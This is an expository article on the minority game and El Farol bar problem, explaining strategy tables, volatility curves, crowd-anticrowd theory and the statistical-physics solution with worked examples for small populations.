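# Minority games and populations that change strategy after losing

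## The bar problem and the minority game, 1994–1997

The minority game is a repeated game in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and the players on the less crowded side win. The physicists Challet and Zhang devised it in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997) as a simplified form of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur set out in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Moro's introductory guide, *The Minority Game*, compares the players to drivers who want an uncongested road, animals that look for food where there are few competitors, and data packets that travel faster through less used routers.

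Neither side is inherently better, because if one were, everyone would choose it and lose. Researchers have therefore studied the population more than the individual players, whom they usually call agents. They ask which mix of strategies a population settles into over many rounds, especially when agents drop a strategy that keeps losing, and whether the population then divides between the two sides better or worse than it would by tossing coins.

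### Arthur's bar

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, where in 1988 a musician played Irish music on Thursday nights. The bar was unpleasant when crowded. Arthur (2004), in *Foreword to The Minority Game*, recalls deciding each week whether to go, knowing that others were making the same decision. He programmed the problem in 1992 and presented it to the American Economic Association in January 1994.

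In the published version, 100 people each decide every week whether to go to the bar. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so people go if they expect fewer than 60 and stay home if they expect more. They can't talk to each other beforehand, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

If everybody used the same supposedly correct method to forecast attendance, a forecast of 35 would lead all 100 people to go, and a forecast of 80 would lead them all to stay home. Either forecast would be false because everyone had believed it, which Arthur, in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, likens to the Liar's Paradox. He was criticizing rational expectations, the practice in economic theory of looking for the one forecasting method that is right on average when everyone uses it. He could find no such method for the bar and concluded that people's expectations must differ. Kets, in *The Costs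 of Miscoordination*, adds that if attendance ever settles down, there must still be lasting differences between people.

Arthur proposed instead that people reason by trial. Each person carries several rules of thumb, acts on the one that has forecast best so far, and switches when another does better. If the last five weeks brought 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 visitors, the rule "same as last week" forecasts 35, and anyone who trusts it goes. The rule "same as five weeks ago", which is also defensible, forecasts 76, and anyone who trusts it stays home.

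Arthur wrote several dozen such rules, copied them many times and gave a random handful to each of 100 simulated people. Nothing after that was random. Each week, everyone followed their most accurate rule and rescored all their rules. Attendance kept fluctuating from week to week, but its average converged to 60. Of the rules in use at any time, about 40 per cent forecast more than 60 visitors and about 60 per cent forecast fewer. Those shares held while individual rules came into use and dropped out, which Arthur compared to a forest that keeps its outline while its trees change.

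Arthur reasoned that if 70 per cent of the active rules forecast a crowd for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then be accurate, more people would follow them, and attendance would rise again. He admitted that this was hard to make exact, and he saw that it fails if every rule forecasts fewer than 60, since then all 100 people always go. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013) argue in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* that the average of 60 was a lucky by-product of an unbiased set of rules, and that other sets can miss it. This weakens the result about the average, but the argument about shared forecasts does not depend on that result.

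At the 1994 meeting Arthur's discussant objected that the problem already had a solution, because people could toss coins. Such a solution does exist. Suppose, as in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), that an uncrowded evening is worth U, a crowded one −C and an evening at home zero. If everyone goes with the probability that makes going worth the same on average as staying home, nobody gains by behaving differently. When U equals C this probability is close to 0.6. Attendance then varies around 60 with a standard deviation of about 5, and the bar is too full in nearly half of all weeks. Arthur had thought of this solution and considered it beside the point. He wanted to know how people act when deduction gives them no answer, and he resisted turning the bar into a formal game because every such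 game has a solution in coin tosses.

### Two sides and an odd number of agents

Challet and Zhang turned the bar problem into a game by making the two options identical, setting the comfort limit at half the population, and requiring the number of agents N to be odd so that one side is always smaller. Agents learn only which side won each round, not how many chose it. Instead of Arthur's rules of thumb, each agent has a few strategy tables, which give a choice for every possible record of recent winning sides. Yeung and Zhang, in *Minority Games*, credit these simplifications with opening the problem to physicists.

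The minority game also shifted the question from average attendance to how far attendance in each round strays from an even split. Because the two sides are identical, average attendance is half the population by symmetry, so there is little to learn from it. Each extra agent on the majority side beyond an even split leaves one place on the winning side unused.

In the notation of most later papers, agent i chooses a_i = +1 or a_i = −1. The net vote A is the sum of all the choices, and its sign, sgn(A), shows the majority side. The payoff is −a_i·sgn(A), so a winner gets +1 and a loser −1. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) still use these rules in *Crowded at the Frontier*, an experiment with language models as players. Challet and Zhang originally gave each winner one point and each loser nothing, which is the same game on another scale. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a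 modified El Farol's bar problem*, use −a_i·A, so losers lose more points when their majority is larger. Kets (2007) writes in *The minority game* that most predictions are qualitatively the same whichever payoff of this kind is used.

Five agents can choose in 32 ways, which fall into three kinds of split:

| Split | Net vote A | Winners | Sum of payoffs | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | ±5 | 0 | −5 | 2 |
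| 1–4 | ±3 | 1 | −3 | 10 |
| 2–3 | ±1 | 2 | −1 | 20 |

The payoffs always add up to −|A|. As N is odd, A is never zero, so losers outnumber winners in every round.

Volatility, written σ²/N, is the variance of the net vote A divided by the number of agents. If all agents toss fair coins, their choices are independent and each has variance 1, so the variances add up to N and the volatility is 1. Nearly every later result is compared with this coin-flip benchmark, and a value below 1 means that agents divide themselves better than chance would. In the table for five agents, the average of A² is (2·25 + 10·9 + 20·1)/32 = 5, which also gives a volatility of 1. The lowest possible volatility is 1/N, when |A| = 1 in every round, and the highest is N, when all agents move together.

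If a population stopped moving, the same side could win every round by one agent. The variance of the net vote A around its average would then be zero, although the sides would still be unequal. Marsili and colleagues therefore use the average of A², which is 1 in that case. The two measures are equal whenever the net vote averages zero.

In some papers "attendance" means the net vote, A, and in others, including the first paper by Challet and Zhang, it means the number of agents on one side. That number is (N + A)/2, so its variance is a quarter of the variance of A, and agents who choose by coin flip give a variance of N/4 instead of N. *Physicists Attempt to Scale the Ivory Towers of Finance* (Farmer, 1999) reports the standard deviation of the attendance record. For 101 agents tossing coins, the same behaviour gives a variance of 101 for the net vote, a variance of 25.25 for the number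 on one side, and a standard deviation of about 5.0 for that number. In some papers "volatility" also means σ² before dividing by N.

### What coin tossing earns

A coin-tossing agent's payoff can be worked out from the two possible cases for the other N − 1 agents, whose number is even.

If the others split evenly, the agent loses whichever side it picks, because its own choice turns that side into the majority. If they do not, one side leads by at least two and a single choice cannot reverse that. The agent's coin then puts it on the winning side half the time, for an average payoff of zero. The expected payoff is therefore minus the probability of an even split among the others:

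payoff per agent = −C(N−1, (N−1)/2) / 2^(N−1)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With three agents, the other two split evenly in 2 cases out of 4, which gives −0.5. With 11 agents, the other ten split evenly in 252 cases out of 1024, which gives about −0.246. The last column below shows the best average any population can reach, −1/N, which requires a net vote of ±1 in every round.

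| N | Coin-flip payoff | Chance of winning | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 25.0% | −0.333 |
| 11 | −0.246 | 37.7% | −0.091 |
| 101 | −0.080 | 46.0% | −0.010 |

When all agents choose by coin flip, each agent's average payoff is close to −0.8/√N for large N. As the population grows, each agent loses less, but the total loss increases. With 101 agents, the majority exceeds the minority by about 8 on average, so about 46 or 47 agents win when 50 could have.

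Under the same approximation, in which the net vote has a bell-shaped distribution around zero, the average payoff is about −0.8 times the square root of volatility divided by N, so a population must cut its volatility to a quarter to halve its average loss. With the payoff of Marsili and colleagues, the average payoff is minus the average of A² divided by N, which is −1 for coin tossers at any population size.

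### Equilibria of a single round

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, or of rules for choosing, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. With five agents, every 2–3 split is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben are on the winning side and Carla, Dev and Eve are on the losing side. If Ann moves, she joins the larger side and loses. If Carla moves, her new side has three members and also loses, so her payoff stays at −1, although her move reverses everyone else's result.

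With five agents, the winners can be any of 10 pairs on either of two sides, which gives 20 equilibria. The other 12 outcomes are not equilibria, because in a 1–4 split any of the four losers could have won by switching sides, and when all five choose the same side, any one of them could have. Kets gives the general count for N = 2k + 1 agents as 2·C(2k+1, k), which is about 4·10²⁹ for 101 agents.

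Another type of equilibrium has every agent toss a fair coin. For an agent facing four coin tossers, either side wins with probability 5/16, the chance that at most one of the four picks it, so neither is a better choice. No other probability shared by all five agents gives an equilibrium, because if they all leaned towards one side, the other side would win more often and each of them would want to go there. The fair coin gives every agent the same expected payoff of −0.375, which is lower than the average of −0.2 in a 2–3 split, where two agents get +1 and three get −1.

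Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, characterise the equilibria in which some players always choose the same side and others choose at random. With five agents, two can always choose each side while the fifth does anything at all. The fifth always loses, because whichever side it joins becomes the majority. In other equilibria, one agent always chooses the same side and the other four each choose that side with the same probability, which is 0.347 under the win-or-lose payoff. The fixed agent then wins 57 per cent of the time and each of the others only 28 per cent, because the others usually choose the opposite side.

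The rules don't determine which three of the five players lose in a 2–3 split. The 20 possible splits differ only in which players take which side, and Kets points out that none ranks above the others or stands out as the natural one to aim for. Players who cannot talk beforehand therefore have no way to agree on one. Marsili and colleagues suggest that if players could talk, two of them might agree always to take opposite sides, with a coin deciding who goes where, and both would profit. Chong and colleagues note that in repeated play, taking turns or choosing randomly in private can serve a similar purpose. Five agents who took turns perfectly would each win two rounds in five.

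The loser's indifference also means that the way agents learn determines where they end up. Kets and Voorneveld compare several learning processes on the same game. In one, players choose a best reply to what they have recently seen the others do, and when two replies are equally good they repeat their last choice. Play then converges to a fixed split, provided players remember at least two rounds. A related process without that tie-breaking rule gives no sharp prediction. The rule matters because a loser in a near-even split faces such a tie. The loser is better off staying if a fellow loser may leave. If Dev moves while Ann and Ben stay, Carla wins by staying and loses by moving with him.

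### Stationary and frozen populations

In many of the models, the population reaches a stationary state even though agents never stop changing strategy. Suppose, for example, that 90 agents each use either strategy X or Y. After each round, every X user switches to Y with probability 0.1, and every Y user switches to X with probability 0.2.

If 60 agents use X and 30 use Y, then on average six leave X and six leave Y, and the shares stay at two thirds and one third. This is the stationary composition, and the population moves towards it from any start. With all 90 agents on X, the expected number falls to 81 after one round, then to about 75 and 70, and on towards 60. Individual agents still switch at the stationary composition, and a user of X keeps it for ten rounds on average.

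A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities that does not change from one round to the next. If an agent uses X with probability 2/3 now, it will use X next round with probability 2/3·0.9 + 1/3·0.2 = 2/3. The same holds for the whole population. Because switching is random, the number of X users is rarely exactly 60 and typically strays by four or five. But once the process has run long enough, the chance of finding any given number of users, such as 55 or 60, stays the same from round to round. The composition gives the average shares, and the distribution also covers the fluctuations around them.

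In a frozen state, no agent switches. If both switching probabilities are zero, the mixture of 60 and 30 persists, but so would 90 and 0 or any other mixture, because the outcome depends entirely on where the population started. A 2–3 split that five agents repeat for ever is frozen in this sense, with the same two agents winning every round. Arthur's bar had a stationary composition, with stable shares of high and low forecasts, but it was never frozen because agents kept changing forecasts.

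A stationary population need not be in a Nash equilibrium either. Kets and Voorneveld study the replicator dynamic, a standard model of evolution in which strategies spread if they earn more than average. In their model, each player position has its own population of agents, and a state is stationary when all the strategies in use within each population earn the same. A state with everyone on one side is stationary because there are no agents on the other side to multiply. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because any one player who switched sides would win.

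In the example, the two switching probabilities were given, but when agents change strategy after losing, these probabilities depend on how often each strategy loses, which depends on how many other agents are using it.

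## Fixed strategy tables and the first simulations, 1997–1999

In the original game of Challet and Zhang, each agent follows whichever of its strategy tables has done best so far, just as the visitors to Arthur's bar chose among their forecasts. The two sides are labelled 0 and 1, and everyone can see which side won each of the last m rounds. This record, or history, can take 2^m forms. For m = 2, the histories are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the older result first. A table has four rows, one for each history, so there are 2⁴ = 16 different tables. There are 256 tables for m = 3, about 4.3 billion for m = 5 and about 10⁷⁷ for m = 8.

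Before play starts, each agent draws S tables at random and keeps them for the whole game. Every round then has the same steps:

1. Each agent takes whichever of its tables has the highest score, and tosses a coin if there is a tie.
2. It makes the choice that this table gives for the current history.
3. The side with fewer agents wins.
4. Every table that gave the winning side gains a point, whether or not its owner used it.
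5. The new winner enters the record and the oldest result drops out.

Agents need at least two tables each, because an agent with only one always responds to a given history the same way. Manuca, Li and colleagues found in *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* that when every agent has one table, play falls into a repeating cycle, with a volatility that varies from run to run around the coin-flip benchmark.

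### One round with five agents

Suppose Ann, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve each hold two tables with m = 2. The record started at 00, and sides 1, 0 and 1 have won the first three rounds, so it is now 01. The digits of each table below are its choices after 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the second digit is its choice for this round.

| Agent | Tables | Scores before | Choice | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
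| Ann | 0110, 1101 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 2 |
| Ben | 1010, 0100 | 3, 0 | 0 | 3, 1 |
| Carla | 0011, 1100 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Dev | 0101, 1111 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1, 3 |
| Eve | 1000, 0001 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 1 |

Ann's tables are tied, but both give side 1. Three agents choose side 0 and two choose side 1, so the net vote is −1 and Ann and Dev win. All tables with a 1 in the second place gain a point, including those Ben and Carla left unused.

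Carla's unused table gets credit for choosing side 1, even though side 1 would have had three agents and lost if she had played it. This happens because agents score their tables as if their own choice did not affect the result.

The history 01 had come up once before, in round 2, when side 0 won. Carla's first table gained a point then, and that point now put it one ahead of her second. She therefore used the first table, joining Ben and Eve on side 0 and making that side the majority.

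### The volatility curve

Challet and Zhang simulated 1001 agents with memories of 6, 8 and 10 rounds, and described agents with longer memories as more intelligent. The number of agents on one side fluctuated less as memory grew. In a mixed population with memories from 1 to 10 rounds, agents with longer memories also won more often, although the advantage levelled off at about 6 rounds.

Longer memory does not always help the population. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* (1997), Savit, Manuca and Riolo varied the memory length m for 101 agents with two strategy tables each. They ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds at every m, drawing new tables for each game. For the shortest memories, volatility was far above the coin-flip benchmark and differed widely between runs. It was lowest at m = 6, where it was below the benchmark, and then rose slowly back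 towards the benchmark as m increased.

They repeated this for populations of 11 to 1001 agents, using 100,000 rounds for the largest. When they plotted volatility against α, the number of histories divided by the number of agents, the results for all populations fell on nearly the same curve. They calculated σ from the number of agents on one side, so coin tossing gives 1/4 on their scale instead of 1.

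Whole-number memories gave only a rough position for the minimum, at α of about 0.5. Manuca and colleagues obtained values in between by ignoring the oldest result in some histories, which merges two rows of the strategy table into one. A table with 11 rows, for example, has m = log₂ 11, or about 3.46. For 101 agents the minimum then lay between m = 5.2 and m = 5.7, and they put it at α of about 0.35. Yeung and Zhang give 0.3374, from the later exact solution. Saw and Chew (2019), in *No-boarding buses*, reran the game 100 times for 20,000 rounds and also found the change near 0.34.

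At small α, volatility is roughly proportional to 1/α. If m stays fixed and the population doubles, volatility doubles, so the typical net vote is a fixed share of the population. Coin tossers do much better in large populations, because their net vote grows only with the square root of N. Near the minimum, the agents do better than coin tossers. If volatility is a quarter, the two sides among 101 agents differ by about 4 on average instead of 8, and 48 or 49 agents win instead of 46 or 47. At large α, the number of winners returns to the coin-tossing level.

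### Why short memories cause herding

Savit and colleagues explained the high volatility at small α by following one history at a time. In a large population with two tables per agent, the first time the history 01 comes up, no table has gained or lost points for its answer to it, so the agents split almost evenly. If side 1 wins, every table that answers 1 to that history gains a point.

When 01 comes up again, an agent whose tables are otherwise level plays a table with a 1 in that row if it has one. Only agents with a 0 there in both tables, about a quarter of the population, choose side 0, so side 0 wins. In a population of 101, that makes about 25 winners. Tables with a 0 in that row then gain a point, which levels the scores again, and the next occurrence of 01 starts afresh. The same reversal happened to the five agents above, when side 0 won after the first 01 and side 1 after the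 second.

Manuca and colleagues checked how often the second occurrence of a history reverses the result of the first. With 101 agents holding two tables each, the result nearly always reversed for the shortest memories and did so about 70 per cent of the time at m = 5.

They also estimated when this effect should fade. Between two occurrences of the same history there are about 2^m other rounds, and each may widen or narrow the score gap between an agent's two tables by a point. The gap follows a random walk, so the chance that it ends where it began is of order 1/√(2^m). About N/√(2^m) agents therefore still respond to the last result together. Their combined effect is larger than the ordinary random fluctuation, of order √N, only while 2^m is smaller than N. The estimate is rough, but it explains why the change depends on the ratio of 2^m to N and comes at an α of order one.

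### What the record reveals

Because the winner alternates, each history is followed by 0 and by 1 equally often when α is small. Savit and colleagues confirmed that with 101 agents and m = 4, side 1 won half the time after each of the 16 possible histories, so no table could do better than chance. When they sorted the same games by the last five winners, side 1 won more than half the time after some records and less than half after others, but the agents' tables had no rows for records that long. An agent with a longer memory than the rest could use such patterns, which is one likely reason agents with longer memories did better in Challet and Zhang's mixed population.

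Predictability, H, measures how well the last m outcomes predict the next one. It is the square of the average net vote that follows each history, averaged over all histories. H is zero below the critical α of 0.34, in what physicists call the symmetric phase, and positive above it, in the asymmetric phase. Savit and colleagues called the symmetric phase efficient, in the economists' sense that traders have used up all the available information. In this game, traders in an efficient market do worse than they would by tossing coins.

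At large α the record is informative, but the agents cannot make good use of it. Manuca and colleagues found that they choose between their two tables almost at random, since a score depends on too many rows for the agents to coordinate. Their choices of side are not random in the same way, because for any given history about half the agents have two tables that agree and so always choose the same side. These fixed choices rarely balance exactly, so the same side tends to win whenever that history returns. The winning side differs between two occurrences of the same history only a third of the time. A player who could write a new table from the record would win more than half the time, but agents in this game must keep the tables they drew.

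Manuca and colleagues found that below the minimum, the agents who win most have two nearly identical tables. Misleading scores have little effect on their choices, so they join fewer crowds. Above the minimum, the similarity of an agent's own tables makes no difference, and the most successful agents are those whose tables differ most from everyone else's.

### Crowds and anticrowds

Neil Johnson's group at Oxford explained the whole curve by counting how many agents use each table. In *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues call the agents who use the same table a crowd, and those who use the exact opposite table its anticrowd. If 20 agents use 0011 and 15 use 1100, 15 from each group cancel out whatever the history, so the two groups together affect the net vote like five agents using 0011.

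Hart and Johnson give the full derivation in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*. For m = 2 they keep only eight of the 16 tables: 0000, 1100, 1010 and 0110, and their opposites 1111, 0011, 0101 and 1001. Any two of these are either opposites or agree in exactly half their rows. Simulations with this reduced set give almost the same volatility as simulations with all 16.

Let n_R be the number of agents using table R, and a_R its choice for the current history, written as +1 or −1. The net vote is the sum of a_R·n_R over all tables. Its square contains a product a_R·a_R′ for every two tables. Averaged over all histories, this product is 1 for a table with itself, −1 for a table with its opposite, and 0 for any other two. With R̄ as the opposite of R, what remains is:

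σ² = sum over all pairs of opposite tables of (n_R − n_R̄)²

The derivation assumes that all histories occur about equally often and that the number of agents using a table does not depend on the current history.

To estimate the crowds, rank the eight tables by score. With S = 2, an agent uses the top table if it holds at least one copy, and the chance of that is 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64. For the following ranks the chances are 13/64, 11/64 and so on down to 1/64. When memory is short, the opposite of the best table is the worst, the opposite of the second best is the second worst, and so on. For 101 agents this gives:

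| Ranks of the two opposite tables | Crowd | Anticrowd | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | 23.7 | 1.6 | 22.1 | 488 |
| 2 and 7 | 20.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 | 249 |
| 3 and 6 | 17.4 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 90 |
| 4 and 5 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 10 |

The squares add up to 837, and dividing by 101 gives a volatility of about 8.3. If the difference in each pair had been only five agents, the volatility would have been about 1, the same as when agents choose by tossing coins.

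The value of 8.3 is an upper estimate because it assumes that every popular table has an unpopular opposite. If the pairing were random, volatility would be about 4.7. Most simulated runs with 101 agents in *Generalized strategies in the Minority Game* (Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, 2000) fall between these two values. In those runs, the typical net vote is between 22 and 29, which leaves 36 to 40 winners. The same calculation gives 45 or 46 winners for coin tossers.

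As m grows, agents hold a smaller fraction of all the tables. Some have only poor tables and must play one of them, so anticrowds grow while crowds shrink. With 101 agents and m = 5, the opposite of the most popular table is also among the most popular, and the two groups largely cancel, which puts volatility at its minimum. At longer memories, hardly any two agents use the same table or opposite ones. Each agent then acts as a crowd of one with no anticrowd, so the squared crowd sizes add up to about N and volatility is about 1.

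For this last region, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues derive a volatility of about 1 − (SN − 1)/2^(m+1). With 101 agents and two tables each, the formula gives 0.90 at m = 10 and 0.61 at m = 8. At m = 6 it gives a negative number, so it cannot be used near the minimum.

When they put the crowd sizes measured in simulations into the sum of squares, the result closely matched the simulated volatility for S = 2, 3 and 4 at every memory length. This is good evidence that crowding accounts for the curve, but not a full prediction, because the crowd sizes came from the simulations.

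### More tables, other payoffs and absent agents

Extra tables make the population perform worse. Challet and Zhang gave 1001 agents with m = 5 between two and nine tables each, and success generally fell as the number of tables rose. The agents who switched tables most often also tended to win least. The crowd explanation is that an agent with many tables nearly always has a good one, so few agents are forced into the anticrowds. Manuca and colleagues worked out the extreme case where everyone holds every table. Every second time a history occurs, all agents choose the same side and nobody wins. The volatility is (N + 1)/2, which is 51 for 101 agents.

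The minimum also becomes shallower and moves to larger α as S increases. Yeung and Zhang give its position as about 0.34 + (S − 2)/2. With five tables per agent, which Challet and Zhang used in most of their runs, the minimum is at about α = 1.84. For 1001 agents, this corresponds to a memory of almost 11 rounds, longer than any they tried. If the agents in their first comparison also had five tables, that would explain why they saw only improvement from m = 6 to m = 10.

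Changing the reward has little effect. In *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, Li, VanDeemen and Savit tried rewards that rose steeply as the minority shrank, and others that favoured large minorities. The minimum stayed near α = 0.35 in every case. To profit from small minorities, agents would have to take turns losing, which they cannot arrange by ranking their tables by total score.

Herding depends on the same agents meeting every round. Saw and Chew let a random half of a pool of 2N agents play each round, as when different passengers wait for each bus. Volatility then decreased slightly as the memory length m became smaller, instead of rising sharply.

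### Does the record have to be true?

In the physicist Andrea Cavagna's 1998 paper *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, all agents see the same new random history each round instead of the real one, then respond to it and score their tables as usual. For 101 agents, averaged over 100 games, the volatility curve was the same as with real histories, including its minimum, which again became shallower with larger S. When each agent instead received its own random history, the population did no better or worse than coin tossers.

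Cavagna concluded that agents only need to share the same information, true or false, and that m matters only because it sets the number of rows in a strategy table. This fits the explanations above, because the alternation between winners requires a history to recur, for whatever reason, and the sum over crowds and anticrowds requires only that all histories occur about equally often.

Challet and Marsili based their reply, *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (2000), on that second condition, pointing out that real histories are not all equally common. In the asymmetric phase, one side wins more often than the other after some histories. Because each winning side becomes part of the next history, this bias makes some histories more frequent than others. The winning sides form a correlated series, whereas Cavagna's random histories are independent and equally likely. Challet and Marsili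 concluded that the two games are qualitatively similar but that memory does matter, and that the difference can be calculated from how often each history occurs. According to Yeung and Zhang, the difference in volatility is small.

Below the critical α, the two sides win equally often after each history, so this bias disappears. Larger simulations showed that memory still matters there, although researchers at first thought it irrelevant. In *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* (2004), the volatility curves for real and random histories separate once α is below about 0.2. *Effective memory of the minority game* (2006) also reports substantial differences in the symmetric phase.

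Acosta, Caridi and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Full Strategy Minority Game* that, for α between about 0.01 and 0.2, the single curve of Savit and colleagues holds for all population sizes only if the histories are random. If the histories are real, volatility at a given α rises with the number of agents, N. It also rises with N if the histories come up in a fixed rotation, so the effect does not require a true record.

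Acosta and colleagues traced the size of the crowds to the number of histories that have come up an odd number of times, since only these leave tables with unequal scores. They also proved that the winner always alternates in a population with exactly one agent for each possible pair of tables. For m = 2, that population has 136 agents.

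## The game solved with statistical physics, 1999–2005

The sum over crowds and anticrowds reproduces the volatility curve only when the crowd sizes are taken from simulations. From 1999 the physicists Damien Challet, Matteo Marsili and Riccardo Zecchina derived much of the curve from the rules alone. They used methods developed for spin glasses, magnetic materials in which each atom can point one of two ways and is subject to a random mixture of pulls from the others. An agent with two strategy tables also has two states, and the randomly assigned tables determine how its state affects the other agents.

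In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina showed that when agents choose strategies by their scores, the population reaches the state in which past outcomes are least useful for predicting the next winning side. More agents would win in some other states that the same strategy tables allow.

### Learning as a minimisation

In the derivation, each agent has two tables, + and −, and the payoff is −a·A, so points grow with the size of the net vote. Each of the P = 2^m histories comes up at random with probability 1/P.

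An agent's two tables agree in about half their rows, and after those histories its choice is fixed. Let Ω_μ be the sum of all agents' fixed choices after history μ. In the other rows the choice depends on the table in use. Let ξ_iμ be agent i's choice there when it uses table +. It is then −ξ_iμ with table −, and ξ_iμ is zero where the tables agree. Finally, let x_i be the agent's lean, which is the share of rounds in which it uses table + minus the share in which it uses table −. The average net vote after history μ is

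⟨A⟩_μ = Ω_μ + Σ_i ξ_iμ·x_i

and predictability is the average of its square:

H = (1/P) Σ_μ ⟨A⟩_μ²

After each round, a table that gave the choice a gains −a·A points. The score of table + minus that of table − therefore changes by −2ξ_iμ·A. Averaged over all histories, the change is

−(2/P) Σ_μ ξ_iμ·⟨A⟩_μ = −∂H/∂x_i

The score gap therefore shifts in favour of the table whose use would lower H, and the agent uses that table more often. Every agent does this, so H keeps falling until no agent can lower it further by changing how often it uses each table.

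For example, suppose there are only two histories, and the net vote averages +6 after the first and −2 after the second, so H is (36 + 4)/2 = 20. Ann's tables differ only after the first history, and she has been using both equally. Each time that history comes up, her table that gives −1 gains six points on average and the other loses six, so she ends up using only the −1 table. The average net vote after that history falls to +5, and H falls to 14.5.

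The average of A² contains a second term:

σ² ≈ H + ½ Σ_i (1 − x_i²)

This term is the noise that agents make by alternating between tables. It disappears if every agent keeps to one table, but the scores do not lead agents to do that. Suppose that after some history the other agents balance on average, and Ann and Ben each have two tables that disagree there. If both use their tables equally and at random, they add nothing to H but add 2 to the average of A² after that history. If Ann always chooses +1 there and Ben always −1, they add nothing to H or to the average of A². Both would lose less in the second arrangement, but H is the same in both, so their scores do not favor it.

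### Averaging over the deal of tables

The lowest possible H depends on which tables the agents hold. With 101 agents and a memory of five rounds, the tables dealt to them contain 6,464 random entries. But in a very large population, nearly all deals lead to the same lowest H per agent, so an average over deals describes a typical deal.

Challet and colleagues calculated this average with the replica method. They defined Z as the sum of e^(−βH) over all possible leans of all agents. As β grows, the states with the lowest H dominate the sum, and −(ln Z)/β approaches the minimum of H. The average of ln Z over all deals is hard to calculate directly, but the average of Z^n for a whole number n is easier, because it describes n copies, or replicas, of the population with the same tables. As n goes to zero, (Z^n − 1)/n approaches ln Z, so they derived a formula for whole numbers and extended it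 to zero.

That extension is a leap, but it is supported here because H is quadratic and has a single valley, so all the replicas settle in the same way. A later method that doesn't use replicas also gives the same critical value.

The averaging replaces the whole population with one typical agent, whose two tables differ in merit by a random amount with a bell-shaped distribution. Marsili and colleagues found that the results depend only on the average and variance of the table entries, so random numbers other than +1 and −1 give the same results if their average and variance are the same.

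### Frozen agents

Let g be the number of points per round by which table + beats table − against the votes of everyone else. The agent's own vote is also part of A and counts against the table in use, so the score gap grows by g − x_i per round on average.

If g is 0.4, the gap stops growing when the lean is 0.4, meaning the agent uses the better table in 70 per cent of rounds and the worse one in 30 per cent. If g is greater than 1, even constant use does not cancel the better table's advantage, so the gap grows for ever and the agent never changes tables. Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* (1999), called these agents frozen. Unfrozen agents keep switching because each of their tables looks better than the other while it is idle. Frozen agents earn more on average than unfrozen ones.

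The equations for two tables have no closed solution but are easy to solve numerically. They give the following values for a very large population:

| α | Frozen agents | H/N | Volatility σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.337 (critical) | 66% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.74 |

As more agents join, α falls and the agents offset more of the pattern that the fixed choices leave in the record. H reaches zero at α = 0.3374 and stays there for smaller α. The average loss is proportional to the square root of volatility, so agents at the critical point lose about a third as much as coin tossers.

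Counting equations and unknowns explains the critical value. H is zero only if the average net vote is zero after each of the P histories, which gives P conditions. Only the unfrozen agents can adjust their leans to meet them. The conditions can all hold once there are as many unfrozen agents as histories, so the critical α equals the unfrozen share of the population. In the table, 66 per cent of agents are frozen at the critical point, so the unfrozen share is 34 per cent, which matches the critical α of 0.34.

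Challet and Marsili had already found the transition in simulations, at α of about 0.34. The share of frozen agents dropped abruptly to zero there, because no table can keep gaining on another without predictability. They also tested agents whose two tables were exact opposites. These agents have no fixed choices and so no pattern to offset, and their volatility was at least 1 at every α.

In *Deterministic Dynamics in the Minority Game*, Jefferies, Hart and Johnson doubt that a single critical value of α applies to every individual game. They split the average change in a table's score into a constant bias, which comes from the uneven deal of tables, and a force that pulls the score back. The game's behaviour changes when the bias exceeds this force. Their rough calculation puts the change at α = π/4, or about 0.79, while their simulations put it at about 0.39. Because the bias depends on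 the deal, two games with the same α can fall on different sides of the change. This is consistent with the exact result, which concerns very large populations, but it matters for a game with 101 agents.

### Starting scores

Above the critical α, H has one lowest point, and the population reaches it from any starting scores, even if agents begin with strong preferences for some of their tables. Below the critical α, H is zero along a continuous range of states, and the starting scores determine which one the population reaches.

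To see why, suppose that Ann and Ben hold the same two tables, so every round changes their scores by the same amounts. If Ann starts with table + five points ahead and Ben starts with his tables tied, Ann's lead for table + will always be five points larger than Ben's. When there are more unfrozen agents than histories, such permanent differences exist even if no two agents hold the same tables, because P histories can change the scores in at most P independent ways.

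Marsili and Challet, in *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, found that differences in agents' starting scores help the population, because agents with different scores do not all change tables together when one side wins. If the number of histories stays fixed while the population size N grows, the variance of the net vote stays constant when agents begin with very strong preferences. When they begin with tied scores, the variance grows in proportion to N if they react slowly to new results, and to N² if they always use the top-scoring table, as in the original game.

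### Credit for wins that would not have happened

In the round with five agents described earlier, Carla's unused table gained a point for choosing side 1, although side 1 would have lost if she had joined it. Under the payoff −a·A, an unused table that disagrees with the one she plays gets exactly two points too many, because playing it would have moved the net vote by two towards its choice. Tables disagree in half of all rounds, so the unused one gets one point too many per round on average.

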